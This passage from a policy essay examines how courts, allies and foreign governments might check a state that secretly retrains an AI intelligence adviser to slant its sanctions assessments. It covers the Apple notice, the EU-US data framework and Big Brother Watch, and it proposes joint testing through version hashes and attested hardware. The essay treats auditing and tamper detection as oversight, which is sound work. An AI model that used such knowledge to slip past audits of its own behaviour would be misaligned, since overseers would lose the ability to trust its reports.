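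The order's contents remain secret, and the judges haven't decided whether it is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and the judges said much of it can take place in public. Martin (2026) points out in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the government could still avoid the hearing by withdrawing the order or settling. New customers in Britain still couldn't turn the feature on as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

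American pressure therefore seems to have protected Americans but changed little for the British. This is unsurprising, because a foreign government mostly looks after its own citizens. An ally that learned about the sanctions programme might likewise demand unslanted assessments for itself, and the director could satisfy that demand by sending it drafts from the original adviser.

This kind of pressure also passes mainly between governments, and legislators can be left out. In a letter quoted by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson complained that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but barred it from discussing the matter in further detail with Congress.

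The ruling on secrecy would be harder to repeat in the sanctions case. The judges ruled that way largely because the government had not stayed silent itself. An agency would have a much better chance of keeping the retraining secret if it briefed nobody about it and its allies said nothing in public.

### What Europe obtained for its data

The EU has used access to its market to change how American intelligence agencies work. EU law generally forbids companies to send personal data to a country that doesn't protect it about as well as the EU does. The European Commission twice approved transfers to the United States, but the Court of Justice annulled both approvals, in 2015 and 2020, because of American surveillance laws and the lack of a remedy in court. American companies badly wanted a third approval.

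To get one, President Biden signed an executive order in 2022 that limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate. It also lets Europeans complain to a new Data Protection Review Court without having to prove that anyone spied on them, unlike the American plaintiffs in *Clapper*. The court examines the secret files and can order the agencies to correct a violation, but it tells the complainant only that its review is finished, without confirming any surveillance. A similar body could inspect a retrained adviser and order the agency to restore it while the programme stayed classified.

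The weakness is that the same government runs the court, which is part of the Justice Department. Its independence rests on an order that any president can change, as noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* objects. noyb is the campaign group of Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer behind the two successful court challenges. Biden's order also asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog that Congress created after the 11 September 2001 attacks, to review the complaints system every year.

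President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, leaving one member on a board that needs three to act formally. Two of those removed, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, had received emails on 21 January asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They sued, and in May Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them, finding that a president who could dismiss members at will would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee (The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

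In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended Walton's order. *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025) reports that the court later put the appeal on hold to wait for *Trump v. Slaughter*. The appeal still seemed undecided in mid-November 2026, when James urged the judges to side with the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026). Their decision will matter for AI auditors, because the board mainly reviews and reports, as an evaluator of government AI would. But the board is part of the executive branch, so even if it loses, the decision wouldn't settle what protection Congress can give an office of its own.

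The data agreement remains in force despite the removals. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). The judges assessed American protections as they stood in 2023, when the Commission approved the agreement, so they did not consider the later removals. Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the case, has appealed to the Court of Justice.

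*Slaughter* then created a second problem, because the Commission's approval cites the independence of the Federal Trade Commission 259 times, by noyb's count. The EU's data protection authorities asked the Commission in July 2026 to review the agreement. Officials on both sides defended it in November (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the ruling chiefly concerns how companies handle data, not what governments can see. That is a reasonable answer about *Slaughter*, but it doesn't address the loss of the privacy board, whose job was to watch the government.

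More than 3,700 organisations take part in the agreement, and suspending it would hurt European businesses as well as American ones. Europe had its greatest leverage before it signed. Afterwards, the United States could weaken one of the watchdogs, and the Commission had strong reasons to overlook it. A foreign government bargaining for candor protections should therefore ask for terms that lapse automatically, such as market access that ends unless an independent auditor files a report each year.

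### Could a human rights court supervise an AI adviser?

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against Council of Europe members, has set rules for how governments supervise their intelligence agencies. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), campaigners and journalists challenged Britain's bulk interception of communications, which they had learned about from Edward Snowden's leaks. The court accepted that states may intercept in bulk, but only with "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must authorise the operation at the start, somebody must supervise it while it runs, and an independent review must be available afterwards.

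Britain's system failed in three ways. A minister had authorised the warrants, the applications didn't describe the kinds of search terms that analysts would use, and analysts could search for a named person without first getting approval inside the agency. The judgment condemning the law came eight years after the leaks, when Britain had already replaced it.

The reasoning would extend naturally to some AI systems. The court cared about search terms because they determine whose messages an analyst reads. If an AI system makes that choice, its weights serve the same purpose as the search terms, and retraining it resembles replacing one secret list of terms with another. An independent supervisor could hardly review the retraining without seeing the old version, the new one and the reasons for the change.

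Retraining the sanctions adviser would be harder to challenge. *Big Brother Watch* rests on the rights to private life and free expression, and a slanted assessment of another country's oil trade doesn't invade anyone's privacy. The court is generous about who may complain of secret surveillance, and in *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) it let a Russian editor sue without showing that anyone had listened to his calls. But he could name the right at stake, which a voter whose ministers read bad analysis would struggle to do.

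A shipping firm whose account the government had frozen could get further, as it could in an American court. In the *Kadi* litigation, about a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that the authorities must support at least one of their reasons with evidence that judges can check, even if that evidence is secret. The firm could ask for the same check, but the adviser's slanted drafts would pass it unless the judges asked how the agency had produced them.

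None of this binds the United States or China, which belong to neither system. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

### What allies can withhold, and what they can check

An ally that receives the agency's assessments has its own archive, which the director can't rewrite. The engineers changed the agency's copies of several hundred old reports, but the ally still has the originals, which say that the sanctions are failing. It would notice that the assessments had switched to reporting progress and could ask what new evidence explained the change. Under the usual rules of intelligence sharing, though, it couldn't pass the originals to the director's parliament or a newspaper without his agency's permission.

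Allies react to signs of politicisation. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with American agencies and were watching for politicisation and human rights violations. Cutting off all sharing is a much weaker threat, because most allies receive more from the United States than they give. The United States used this leverage as the stronger side when it paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025.

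An ally can also simply stop believing the reports. Suppose it thinks the sanctions are as likely to be working as failing. A candid adviser would always report correctly, in this simplified example, and a slanted one would always report progress. If the ally puts the chance of slanting at s, then after reading a report of progress it should believe that the sanctions are working with probability

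0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5s) = 1 / (1 + s)

If an ally has no suspicion that a government has tampered with its AI adviser, the adviser's report fully convinces it. If the ally thinks there is a 20% chance of tampering, the report leaves it 83% sure of the conclusion. At a 60% chance, it is only 63% sure, barely more than before it read the report. Sanctions usually need allies to join them, so a government that wants to persuade others has a selfish reason to prove that nobody has tampered with its adviser. This pressure works best on a government whose advisers are candid, since it would gain most from the proof.

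Joint testing could provide that proof. The agency could give the ally a hash of each version and let the ally's experts send test questions to the adviser through attested hardware. The ally could write the questions from its own archive. Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, but for testing frontier models, not other governments' secret advisers. An agency might still refuse, because it would learn from the questions what the ally was worried about, and the answers might expose the agency's own sources.

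Allies may also want the slanted answer. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President Bush cited British intelligence for the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, although the CIA had doubts. Both governments were making the case for the same war. Similarly, an ally that had staked its reputation on a set of sanctions would be a poor judge of an AI adviser that praised them.

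The EU could also apply pressure by restricting access to its market, which would be easier to do to companies than to governments. It might require any company that sells models in Europe to disclose whether it alters models at a government's request. But American secrecy law could forbid the company to answer truthfully about a classified version, and the company would then have to choose between breaking that law and leaving a large market. The most likely result is an exemption for classified work.

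### When foreign pressure backfires

A government under foreign pressure can accuse its critics at home of working for foreigners. Since 2012, Russia has required many groups that receive money from abroad to register as "foreign agents", and Georgia passed a similar law in 2024. If the neighbour under sanctions were the first to criticise the sanctions programme publicly, the director would have little need to answer the criticism.

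The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that criticism from rivals often provokes defiance, while friends have more influence but are less willing to criticise. The Apple case fits this pattern. American pressure didn't discredit Apple's British critics, and public remarks by Trump and Gabbard helped to show that the order was no longer a secret. But Britain and the United States are allies, and the British campaigners could already go to a court in their own country.

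Foreign governments would do the least damage by asking for things that favour no side in the domestic argument, such as a stored copy of the old adviser. They could also do what they ask of others first, since a demand for candour would be easy to dismiss if it came from a state that retrains its own advisers in secret.

### A state without independent courts or a free press

Suppose the sanctions adviser belonged to China instead. Chinese law openly regulates what AI models may say. The rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. They also call for accurate and reliable output. A 2024 technical standard sets numerical limits for the political requirements. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and at most 5% of a set it should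 answer. Each set must contain at least 500 questions.

These rules cover services offered to the public, not models that an organisation uses only internally, so an agency may give its officials a franker adviser than citizens get. China's leaders have long wanted similar frankness from people. Journalists at the state news agency Xinhua write confidential "internal reference" reports for officials on subjects too sensitive to publish.

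But an internal adviser built on a public model may leave out the same things the public model does, and officials may not ask for unwelcome information. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous grain harvests that didn't exist, and the state took grain based on those figures. In 1959, Mao Zedong removed the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the policy. The famine killed tens of millions of people. No law or foreign government could have made local officials report honestly, and it is hard to see what would make a secret Chinese AI adviser give accurate answers today.

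Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so outsiders can examine and even retrain them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. The retrained version helps foreign users, and perhaps researchers who want to measure what the original leaves out, but it doesn't change the copy a ministry uses for advice.

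Outsiders have had more success by publishing good evidence. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began measuring fine-particle pollution and posting the readings online every hour. The air was often far worse than official reports suggested. By the time a Chinese official demanded in 2012 that foreign embassies stop, Chinese cities had begun publishing their own readings of the same pollutant. Akshaya Jha and Andrea La Nauze (2022) studied American embassies' monitors around the world and found that fine-particle pollution fell by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre after the embassies started posting readings.

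The same approach could work for sanctions. Ship-tracking companies and satellites can follow the neighbour's oil tankers, and its customers publish trade figures. If an outsider combined these every month, ministers who saw the results would have a reason to doubt the drafts, even if the director filtered the results out of the new adviser's document feed. This wouldn't restore the old adviser, though, and it works only for facts that outsiders can measure, which excludes most of what an intelligence agency knows about another government's intentions. It also needs continued funding. The State Department stopped sharing its embassies' air readings in March 2025, citing its budget.
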